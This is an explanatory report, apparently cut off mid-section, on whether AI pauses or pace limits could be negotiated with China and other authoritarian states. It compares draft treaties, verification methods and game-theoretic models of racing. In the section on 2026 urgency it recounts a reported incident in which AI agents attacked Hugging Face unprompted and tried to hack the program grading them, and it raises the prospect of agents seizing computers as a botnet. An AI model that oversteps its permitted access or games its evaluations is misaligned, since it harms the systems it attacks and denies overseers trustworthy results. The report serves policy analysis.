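# Can an AI pause be negotiated with China and other authoritarian states? Agreements from narrow bans to a worldwide halt

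## What a negotiated limit on AI would involve

A negotiated limit on artificial intelligence (AI) is an agreement in which states promise one another to restrict how they build or use AI systems, or how fast they improve them. Governments have made comparable promises about nuclear and chemical weapons. Possible AI agreements range from two governments keeping a line open for emergencies and otherwise carrying on as before, to every country ceasing to build more capable systems. Whether China and other authoritarian states would sign and then comply depends heavily on which agreement they are offered.

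### Frontier AI and compute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building them. A model is a program that has learned its behaviour from enormous amounts of text and other data. Developers call the learning phase training and the use of the finished model inference. Both require compute, which means the chips, data centres and electricity that models run on.

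Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers. As a rule of thumb, the total is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the data-centre chip commonly used as a unit for comparing others ("H100-equivalents"), performs close to 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. Ten thousand H100s would finish the run in about seventeen days, while a hundred would take nearly five years.

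Many proposals start from compute because tens of thousands of chips fill large buildings and draw tens of megawatts, which makes them easier to detect than ideas or software crossing a border. But better training methods reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a cap measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) that constrains developers today may constrain them much less in a few years.

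Very few organisations can pay for training at this scale. Six companies took part when White House officials met signatories of a voluntary American safety accord on 3 December: SpaceX, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). All of them build frontier models except Nvidia, which mainly designs chips. China also has a small group of developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for Washington, calling the two countries "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers". An agreement between the two governments could therefore cover most frontier work, which is a much easier starting point than in climate policy, for example.

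A limit on data centres inside China would not cover all the compute China uses, because some of it is rented abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. American rules on remote access issued in November 2026 may lower that share. Either way, the limit's reach would depend partly on the states that host these data centres.

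### Five levels of agreement

The table lists possible agreements on AI by how much they would require of a state, from least to most. The ordering is this report's own and has no standing in law or diplomacy. A real treaty could combine several levels.

| Level | What the parties accept | What a checker would have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notification | They warn each other of serious AI incidents and exchange information, and restrict nothing | Whether a party kept quiet about an incident |
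| 2. Use ban | They give up one dangerous use of AI, or one kind of assistance from it | Whether anyone still uses AI in that way, perhaps inside an army or a laboratory |
| 3. Development rules | They share duties on how developers build frontier AI | Whether developers followed the rules, and for the same model that they then released |
| 4. Pace limit | They cap how fast capabilities or training runs may grow | How large each training run is, or how capable the new model |
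| 5. Halt | They stop frontier development, between two states or everywhere | Whether a large training run is under way anywhere |

Washington and Beijing reached the level of notification in September 2026, when they agreed on a channel for AI incidents. One side could use it to tell the other that an AI system had entered a foreign power grid by accident and not on orders. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. In mid-November the channel was still not operational, and senior officials were contacting each other directly, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind.)

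The closest precedent for a use ban is from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, as the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* from Centrum.cz recalls. Two years later, Bessent described a broader understanding between Trump and Xi that humans should take part in any military decision. The later understanding is a weak example because it was not in any written statement from the talks, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A written ban on AI help with biological weapons would also be a use ban, but a more specific one.

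Development rules could, for example, require every frontier developer in both countries to test a model for dangerous abilities before release. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Bessent, before the November summit, as expecting the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models". That exchange would still be notification, and the next step up would be a duty to apply the practices. The American companies have moved closer to such a duty by promising their own government that each will hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 to monitor model safety, CNA reports. That promise is voluntary and doesn't include Chinese developers.

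No two governments have agreed on a pace limit, so this example is hypothetical. A treaty might bar any training run from using more than twice the FLOP of the previous year's largest run. Developers could keep training and releasing models, and each generation would still be larger than the last, but the parties would know in advance roughly how large.

In November 2026, the US congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a halt. VOA reported that she urged Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence", using "superintelligence" in its older sense of AI far more capable than humans. She was asking for an American law, and an international agreement to halt would also need a matching commitment from at least China. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told The Straits Times that even "some kind of arms control treaty for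 AI" was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

### Pausing and pacing, alone or together

In a pause, developers stop work and intend to resume it. A moratorium is a pause that governments write into law as a ban. Under pacing, work continues at a limited speed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He says it means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it.

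A pause gives negotiators a clearer line than a limit on the pace of AI development, because a large training run is either under way or not. Limiting the pace requires a measure of progress, and the two obvious measures both have problems. The computing operations used in training (FLOP) can be counted, but the count misses improvements in method. Tests of what a model can do track the danger more closely, but a developer may hold back its best model or dispute the results. However, governments that want the medical and economic benefits of AI to keep arriving would give up less under a pace limit than under a pause.

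Both arrangements provide more time, but its value depends on how people use it. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense because that year's models could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so safety researchers would have had little to study. Current models do show such behaviour, and he believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. His argument about 2023 is plausible, but his estimate of what an extra year would bring is a judgement, and he heads a company that would be subject to the limit and has an interest in its shape.

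A firm or state can pause unilaterally, without negotiation or inspectors, but it then risks losing ground to those that continue. This risk has weighed most with Trump. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he was long adamant that regulation would inhibit American innovation and help China to lead. In a reciprocal pause, each party stops on condition that the other does too, so neither gives up its position, but each must be able to check that the other has stopped. Amodei's three-step plan begins with a unilateral step, in which Anthropic admits outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, and leaves limits on pace until there is coordination among firms and later among governments.

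### Which states count as authoritarian

Here, an authoritarian state is one whose citizens cannot remove their leaders in free elections and whose courts and press have little independence. The relevant cases are China, Russia and the Gulf monarchies. China is the second-strongest AI power. Russia has no developer near the frontier, but its nuclear arsenal might lose value if another state gained a decisive advantage in AI. The Gulf monarchies have money and energy for data centres that others could rent. Any of these states would be a holdout, perhaps an important one, if it stayed outside an agreement and continued or hosted the restricted work.

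Authoritarian states do not form a bloc. In November 2026 Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined Japan, India, the United Kingdom and others in signing an American-led declaration on secure AI supply chains, which committed them to help stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. VOA reports that when a reporter asked about the declaration, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines and forming closed groupings. Amodei does divide governments into democratic and authoritarian ones, and would have the democracies coordinate with the others "to the extent this is possible". A Chinese delegation would be very unlikely to sign a text based on that distinction.

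Regime type still matters because it affects both compliance and how the other side has to check it. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* includes whistleblowers, audits, intelligence and technical devices among the ways to check an agreement. An engineer who wants to reveal a secret training run takes a far greater risk where no independent court or newspaper will protect him. But a leadership with firm control over its companies can order them to stop without passing a law or defending it in court. The history of arms control is a better guide than regime type to whether a state will keep its promise.

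### Four questions for every agreement

Negotiators need satisfactory answers to the same four questions for a hotline as for a worldwide halt: whether each side gains, whether the others can detect cheating, how much a side could gain by cheating undetected, and how the agreement ends. The answers differ greatly between the two.

The benefit of an agreement to each country is how much better off it would be than without one. That benefit is easy to find when the United States and China fear the same thing. For example, neither government wants criminals to use a chatbot to build a pathogen. The benefit is harder to find when a limit would preserve the countries' current positions in the AI race. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the United States' lead. Although this makes the idea more appealing to the United States, it could deter China, unless China values the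 reduction in risk, or some concession elsewhere, more than the chance to catch up.

Verification is how one party checks whether another is keeping an agreement. States already have their own satellites and intelligence, known as national technical means, which may reveal a large data centre but do not show what its chips are computing. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is working on devices that would show this. It lists claims that a data centre might one day prove to outsiders: that its chips run inference and no training, that the model in use is one that passed certain tests, or that training follows agreed code and data. Amodo has an interest in the success of these tools, and what it describes are components and pilots. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, also limit verification, because inspecting the developer does not reveal what other people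 do with their copies.

How much checking an agreement needs depends on how much a party could gain by cheating. A government that hides an AI accident avoids some embarrassment. This may be dangerous, but it doesn't change the balance of power, while secret training during a halt might. Returning to forbidden work secretly or suddenly to gain a lead is called breakout. The other side needs a sufficient response window, which is enough time to respond between detecting the breakout and losing its strategic position. Inspectors who detect a breakout after six months are good enough if it takes three years to produce a lead, but not if it takes four months.

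An agreement may end on a set date, when the parties judge that a safety condition has been met, or when one of them withdraws. Negotiators tend to leave the ending for last, but it affects whether the parties sign and how they behave once they have. A party that has stockpiled chips during a pause will be ahead when it ends, and its rival can foresee this and may stockpile too or refuse to sign. A pause "until AI is safe" also needs someone whom both governments trust to declare that it is. The ending hardly matters for a notification agreement, since either side can stop notifying and be no worse off than before the agreement.

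### Why the matter became urgent in 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being asked to. According to Amodei, they also tried to hack the program that was grading their performance, and individual agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that a more capable swarm, perhaps only six to twelve months away, might seize computers across the whole internet and keep them as a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. He also wants to slow down because AI now does a growing share of the work of building its successors, which he believes has made progress drastically faster since about the summer. Amodei is an interested party, though he admits that Anthropic has had similar, milder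 incidents. He recounts that on 28 July leading figures from all the major developers also asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. In September, however, China's Foreign Ministry rebutted the American companies' call for a slowdown and warned against spreading panic, the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reported in *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026).

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have a dialogue on AI and an agreed incident channel, but neither government has accepted a limit on development. Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ found no details about them or when the two sides would negotiate them.

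## Draft agreements, from single bans to a worldwide halt

The detailed designs for a US-Chinese agreement on AI come from people outside government: a newsletter writer, the head of an AI company, and researchers at two American non-profits. None of these texts has official standing, and the writers disagree about how far governments should limit AI. The texts are most useful as design studies, because specifying which training runs a treaty would forbid, or who may enter a data centre, requires settling questions that a summit statement can leave open.

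### A standing dialogue and a single ban

In September 2026 Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, proposed a permanent Strategic AI Dialogue between the two governments, though he doubts it is politically possible. He drafted the proposal with Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. Bessent would lead for the United States and Vice Premier He Lifeng for China. Delegations would meet for two days every quarter, preferably in Geneva, and the two leaders would attend at least twice a year. Bishop insists on such senior people because earlier dialogues got stuck in bureaucracies with no authority to make decisions.

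His agenda includes AI in nuclear command, fraud, financial stability, unemployment and biological risks such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules). Each item concerns a danger that would hurt both countries and that neither can fully guard against alone. He leaves the wider technological competition out of the talks.

Bishop wants China's Ministry of State Security, its police ministry and the People's Liberation Army to take part in the talks, because civilian regulators could not deal with some of the worst risks. AI companies would advise but not negotiate. Any stricter agreement would need the same participants, since an internet regulator cannot make commitments about a military data centre.

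The dialogue bans nothing, so it needs no inspectors, but Bishop expects it to produce narrow understandings on particular risks. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), published by Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had already suggested official talks on military AI that would build on the 2024 understanding about nuclear weapons.

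Amodei hoped that Trump and Xi would agree in September to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons, according to A Plebe's Site, a blog hostile to him. In the same remarks he described a speed limit on AI progress as a longer-term aim and "very difficult" because of the military incentives to keep moving. The blogger thinks even the narrower hope is foolish. He argues that instruments from the 1950s could detect a nuclear test, but AI work takes place behind firewalls or on machines with no outside connection, so Americans might learn of a violation only when the weapon was used against them.

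Whether the blogger is right depends on what the ban contains. If a government promises that its own laboratories will not use AI to make pathogens, outsiders will struggle to confirm it. But a government could also promise that developers on its territory will make their models refuse such help to anyone, and foreign testers can at least question the models those developers release. Both countries already belong to the 1972 convention against biological weapons, so a promise about their own laboratories would add little to their formal obligations. A promise about developers would add more, and it would also bring the agreement closer to regulating AI development, because someone has to decide which tests a model must pass before release.

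### Outside evaluators and a speed limit

In his September essay, Amodei proposes something close to a development rule. Every frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators, from organisations such as the testing group METR, the same continuing access as its employees. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's commitment to this step, according to Business Day's *Trump dismisses 'very negative forces' warning over AI risks* (2026).

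Amodei regards these evaluators as the key to verifying any limit on pace. This is the essay's most useful idea for a treaty, because people inside a company can see things that satellites can't detect. But it would be hard to apply to an agreement between rivals, since Beijing would want a say in choosing the evaluators, and an American company would be very unlikely to let Chinese inspectors move freely through its offices.

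The pace limit has two parts. In the first, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warns that some forms of this coordination are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competitors who agree to hold back their products look like a cartel. The second part is coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei does not insist on this order and expects some steps to be much harder than others.

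He writes that "global pacing will require cooperation" with China, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). The same essay warns that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world and calls for the United States to keep restricting sales of the most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The state-run Global Times responded by calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

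That reaction was predictable, because pacing alone would keep the United States ahead, and if China also had to do without the best chips, it might not even manage the agreed rate. Anthropic has openly stated, in a paper on AI leadership in 2028, that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI. A Chinese negotiator would read any pacing proposal from the company with that statement in mind.

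*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) goes into more detail about legislation, proposing five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors without people), and pacing of the frontier in general. American legislation would give negotiators wording to start from, though it would not bind Chinese developers. The essay also repeats the call to pursue coordination with China without loosening export controls.

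In the same essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. The worry about authoritarian states is a much stronger objection to a unilateral pause than to a reciprocal one.

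Anthropic has a financial stake in this question. It and OpenAI are both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Business Day notes that each new capability helps to justify the next round of funding, so a slowdown would cost Anthropic money. But Amodei expects coordinated pacing to leave developers' commercial advantage intact, and a rule that slowed every company equally while keeping the best chips from Chinese rivals would suit a leading company very well. These interests are a reason for caution about his claim that a full stop is infeasible, which investors in an AI company would also like to hear, but they don't weaken the case for embedded evaluators.

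Support for preparing a pace limit goes well beyond one chief executive. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, calling on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress (IFP) has since turned the request into recommendations. It proposes that the US use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes work together to develop the technical means of verification. Neither recommendation commits anyone to slow down. IFP describes the aim as creating "option value", and it also asks Congress to ensure companies can build data centres in America.

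Such preparation takes few resources, but it may not happen without prompting. The Center for American Progress, another Washington think tank, argued before the September summit that American officials should raise pacing because key groups might ignore it until at least one of the two governments treated it as a possibility. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reported that experts did not expect a slowdown agreement at that summit, and the two governments did not reach one.

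### A treaty to halt frontier development

The most complete legal text is for the highest level of agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a treaty article by article, with commentary on each, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation known for the view that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. They concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and add a staged version that would begin with transparency measures.

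The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell beforehand which training run would produce it, so the draft forbids large runs in general. People could keep using existing models.

**Parties.** The United States and China would found the coalition, and nearly every other state would have to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries halted without global enforcement, the next developer would reach the frontier in perhaps a couple of years. The two countries would offer other states security and access to AI infrastructure in return for joining, and sanction those that still refused. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is a special case because of its disputed status. International nuclear inspections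 are a good precedent, because Taiwan accepts them under an arrangement that includes the United States, despite being outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

**Treaty governance.** An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would decide by consensus. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body would keep the registers, propose changes to the thresholds and coordinate inspections. Its director-general could change a threshold immediately if delay were dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Amendments would take effect as soon as the Council agreed on them. The United States and China could therefore change the rules for all members without the others having a vote, which countries such as India or France might find hard to accept.

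**Training.** The limits depend on the number of operations in a run:

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free, with no report |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits code and data beforehand and uses only listed techniques; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
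| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

The draft's training ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed the ceiling by the middle of 2025. Nobody can recall the open-weight ones, so the draft separately limits further training. Their users could keep running them but could not improve them much.

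**Chips.** Each party would have 120 days to find every cluster in its territory with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, move it to a declared facility and register it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. The threshold follows from the limits on training. Running at half of peak speed in a fast, low-precision format, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, they reach 10²² FLOP, where training must be reported, in about a week, but need two years to reach 10²⁴, where it is forbidden. An undeclared cluster just under the threshold could therefore complete a run that its owner should have reported, but could hardly complete a forbidden one.

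Scher and colleagues think inspectors would easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and would probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. Their legal limit is far below the size they are confident anyone could detect, so the treaty depends on domestic police, sales records and informants to find clusters between those two sizes.

New chips would be supervised from the factory onwards. Members could buy them, but the draft presumes that sellers would refuse non-members, giving those states a reason to join. The Council could also cap yearly production to stop any party from building up a large stock and then withdrawing.

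**Research.** A ceiling on FLOP would become less effective over time without a limit on research as well. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a dangerous capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP now would take only 10²² in a little more than four years, and anyone could then train a model with it without reporting anything. The draft therefore restricts work on better training methods for general-purpose models, on training spread over many scattered computers, and on better AI chips. Parties could not fund, teach or publish any such research that the technical body classed as prohibited. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would still be allowed.

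To check compliance with the restrictions on research, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where former AI researchers now work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, so there would be relatively few people to monitor. They admit that the monitoring might miss a few people pursuing a quite different approach on ordinary computers. They also call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and acknowledge that governments could abuse the surveillance. But they argue that a race to superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of it, which would be a greater danger to freedom. This argument is persuasive only to readers who already think superintelligence is close.

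A party that suspects another of a violation would ask for an explanation, and the other would have five days to give it. If doubts remained, the Council could order a challenge inspection. Inspectors would get access to the site within 24 hours, and no country would face more than 20 such inspections a year. A serious weakness is that the Council orders inspections by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. The two countries would also run their own intelligence efforts and receive everything the technical body learns, so a refusal would at least look suspicious.

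If sanctions and diplomacy failed, the draft would allow any party with credible evidence to act alone, through cyber sabotage, seizure of chips or, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. The Council would review the action afterwards. Members would agree in advance not to treat a proportionate strike as an act of aggression. Scher and colleagues point to past action against Iran and Iraq, including the 2025 air strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities. But neither country had nuclear weapons. The threat would be less credible against China, or against Russia if it refused to join, because carrying it out would be far more dangerous.

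The draft has no expiry date, but it provides for a review conference every three years. Its authors suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a multi-year record of solving problems in alignment (making an AI's goals match what its makers intend) and experts agree that their methods work. Since the Council decides by consensus, either founder could keep the ban in force.

Scher and colleagues focused their draft on training because running the models of August 2025 did not seem to contribute much to building superintelligence. They warned that once a model could automate a substantial part of AI research, governments would also have to control its use, which would require more intrusive checks. Amodei's account of what has happened since the summer of 2026 suggests that this point is near or already past. A negotiator who used the draft today would need to add rules on running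 models, which it largely leaves out.

### Plan A: a rising ceiling, then a pause

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, would let development continue for years under joint supervision before stopping it. Its *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, presents this course, called Plan A, as a year-by-year story that is a recommendation, not a forecast. In the story, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks that people cannot prevent superintelligence altogether but can delay it until the world is ready.

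The agreement starts with chips, as MIRI's does. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, has both governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through sales records and the size of data centres. They then move the chips into licensed sites where each country's auditors can watch what the other is doing. The scenario estimates that this would account for 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The equipment for monitoring the sites does not exist yet and would take one or two years to prepare.

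From the early 2030s, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek train stronger models inside these sites. A ceiling limits how capable the models may be, and the two governments raise it together, at the same rate for both countries. This limits the pace of AI development by capability, whereas MIRI's thresholds are set in operations. The governments would have to agree on the tests and on when each increase is safe. Other countries join later and have little say, but they get access to the models, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth.

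In the mid-2030s both countries stop raising the ceiling on AI capability, at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans. They keep these systems in guarded data centres, monitored by people and other AI systems, and set them to work on alignment. This is a much later stopping point than MIRI's. Semafor quotes Kokotajlo as saying his group are "not exactly de-growthers", and the scenario does include rapid growth. The economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8 per cent of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which introduces an interview with him.

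According to a column by the company Timewell, the scenario sketches four alternatives to Plan A: sabotage of China, spending some of the American lead on safety, racing at full speed, and an indefinite halt, called Plan S. MIRI's treaty is close to Plan S. Astral Codex Ten explains that the group would rather not wait that long because arms control agreements tend to collapse within a few decades, hidden chips could eventually produce something dangerous, and improving technology might one day allow a university laboratory to train what now takes a giant data centre. Scher and colleagues share the last worry, but they propose restricting the research that would make such training possible.

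Plan A explains what China gains more clearly than Amodei's plan does. In the scenario, Beijing agrees partly because it is losing the race and prefers an enforced tie to defeat. Friedman replies in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that this moves the difficulty to Washington. China would receive access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, and American politicians would probably reject those concessions. But a deal that preserved the American lead would look like containment to Beijing. Friedman's point is sound, and better auditing equipment would not resolve the dispute, because it is about who ends up stronger.

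The authors also argue that cheating in secret would not be worthwhile, because they give a covert project less than a 10 per cent chance of winning. A reader on the AI Futures Project's own blog objected that China might sign and cheat anyway, because slowing America down would be a gain even if the secret project failed. The reader did not account for China slowing its own open work too, or losing the agreement's benefits if it were caught. But the objection does show that a low chance of outright victory is not enough to deter cheating, since the expected penalty must also outweigh the smaller gains.

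Governments would have to concede the most in Plan A's final stage. Around 2040, when researchers are very sure that the AI systems are aligned, the two countries give them final authority over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons, while human leaders continue to make ordinary policy. Development towards superintelligence then resumes. It is hard to imagine Trump, Xi or any likely successor signing an agreement that includes this stage. But the joint control of chips and the shared ceiling do not depend on it, so governments could adopt those measures and leave the final stage for later negotiation.

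### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Level | What it forbids | Who checks | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop's Strategic AI Dialogue | 1. Notification | Nothing | No one; officials exchange information | It is permanent, but either side could stop attending |
| The ban Amodei hoped for in September | 2. Use ban | Using AI to develop biological weapons | Open | Open |
| Amodei's pacing plan | 3 and 4. Development rules, pace limit | Frontier work without outside evaluators; progress faster than the agreed limit | Evaluators inside each company; between states, open | Open |
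| The treaty by Scher and colleagues | 5. Halt | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; undeclared clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents; research that leads towards superintelligence | A technical body, American and Chinese inspectors, and national intelligence services | When the United States and China agree that development is safe |
| Plan A of the AI Futures Project | 3 and 4, then 5 | Unmonitored AI data centres; models above a shared, rising ceiling; from the mid-2030s, any rise in that ceiling | Each country's auditors in the other's data centres | Around 2040, once researchers are very sure that AI is aligned |

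## Game theory: when rivals would agree to stop

Friedman objected to Plan A because he thought each government would judge a deal by who ends up stronger. Game theorists study choices where one side's result depends on what the other does. A game has players, their options, and payoffs, which are numbers that rank the outcomes for each player. A pair of choices is an equilibrium if neither player would gain by changing its choice alone. No court can make states keep to a pause, so a pause lasts only if it is an equilibrium.

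### A worked game

In this illustrative game, the United States and China each choose whether to pause frontier development or race. The first number in each cell is the American payoff, and the second is the Chinese payoff. These numbers are not estimates.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China pauses, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by pausing, because it falls behind. The United States does better by racing whatever China does, and China faces the same payoffs. Both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 from a joint pause. People who argue that a pause is impossible usually rely on this reasoning, known as the prisoner's dilemma.

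*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the same result by defining a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's capability weighted by how bitter the rivalry is. Under this formula, any country that pauses alone loses security. But the formula omits the danger of the AI itself, which the paper treats as a more distant worry than defeat.

Suppose that any race, by one country or both, carries a probability *p* of a catastrophe that leaves the racers with nothing. Racing alone is then worth 4(1 − *p*). This is less than the 3 from a mutual pause when *p* is above 1/4, so a country that expects its rival to pause does best by pausing too. But mutual racing is still an equilibrium. Against a racing rival, a country gets 0 by pausing and 2(1 − *p*) by racing, which is better unless catastrophe is certain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic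 Risk* (2025) describes the same trap, in which players keep racing however large the shared catastrophe is, because a country that stops alone does not escape a disaster its rival causes.

Above *p* = 1/4, then, the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. If both governments put the danger at 40 per cent, each should pause only if it is more than two-thirds confident that the other will. At 50 per cent, the confidence required falls to just over half. A treaty, or even a well-prepared summit, could provide some of that confidence.

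Inspectors can provide more. If they catch a cheater with probability *q*, and both countries then go back to racing, cheating is worth (1 − *p*)(4 − 2*q*). It is no longer worthwhile when that value falls below 3.

| Probability of catastrophe in a race (*p*) | Cheating does not pay if the probability of detection (*q*) is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 |
| 0.1 | 1/3 |
| 0.2 | 1/8 |
| Above 0.25 | No detection needed |

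The more governments fear a race, therefore, the less verification a pause needs, although fear can't replace verification entirely. Each government acts on its own estimate of *p*, so the agreement has to give the less worried of the two enough reason to comply. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that even responsible actors will disagree about what is safe, and warns that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder to debate the risks in public.

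An agreement also needs less checking where a cheater has less to gain. If secretly breaking a narrow use ban were worth 3.2 instead of 4, a one-in-six chance of detection would be enough even at *p* = 0.

### Racing with more or less care

Governments that race to build AI still choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also its probability of success; otherwise it causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

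When no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, the probability of disaster with *n* teams is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if that number is negative. With μ = 1 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the risk is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces their risk to zero. If two teams with full enmity know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50 per cent to two-thirds, because a leader with a competitor close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

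That is a problem for anyone who wants to begin with an exchange of information. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find more mixed effects. Countries that learn about each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, but they may also discover that they are close. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead brings a large chance of victory. The effect of sharing information therefore depends on what the parties disclose. Test results would show how good a data centre owner's best model is, while proof that the data centre is not training a model would not.

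The danger also depends on speed. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, leaves researchers less time to make systems safe at each level of capability and draws people and computing power away from that work. A pace limit could therefore lower *p* without stopping anyone, which is the best game-theoretic argument for it.

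### When losing control is worse than losing the race

In the worked game, a catastrophe is no worse than falling behind. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues drop that assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). In their model, two states choose between a moratorium and a race, and a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI. A safe victory is worth 1, and a loss of control gives both states a payoff of −*C*, where *C* may be much more than 1.

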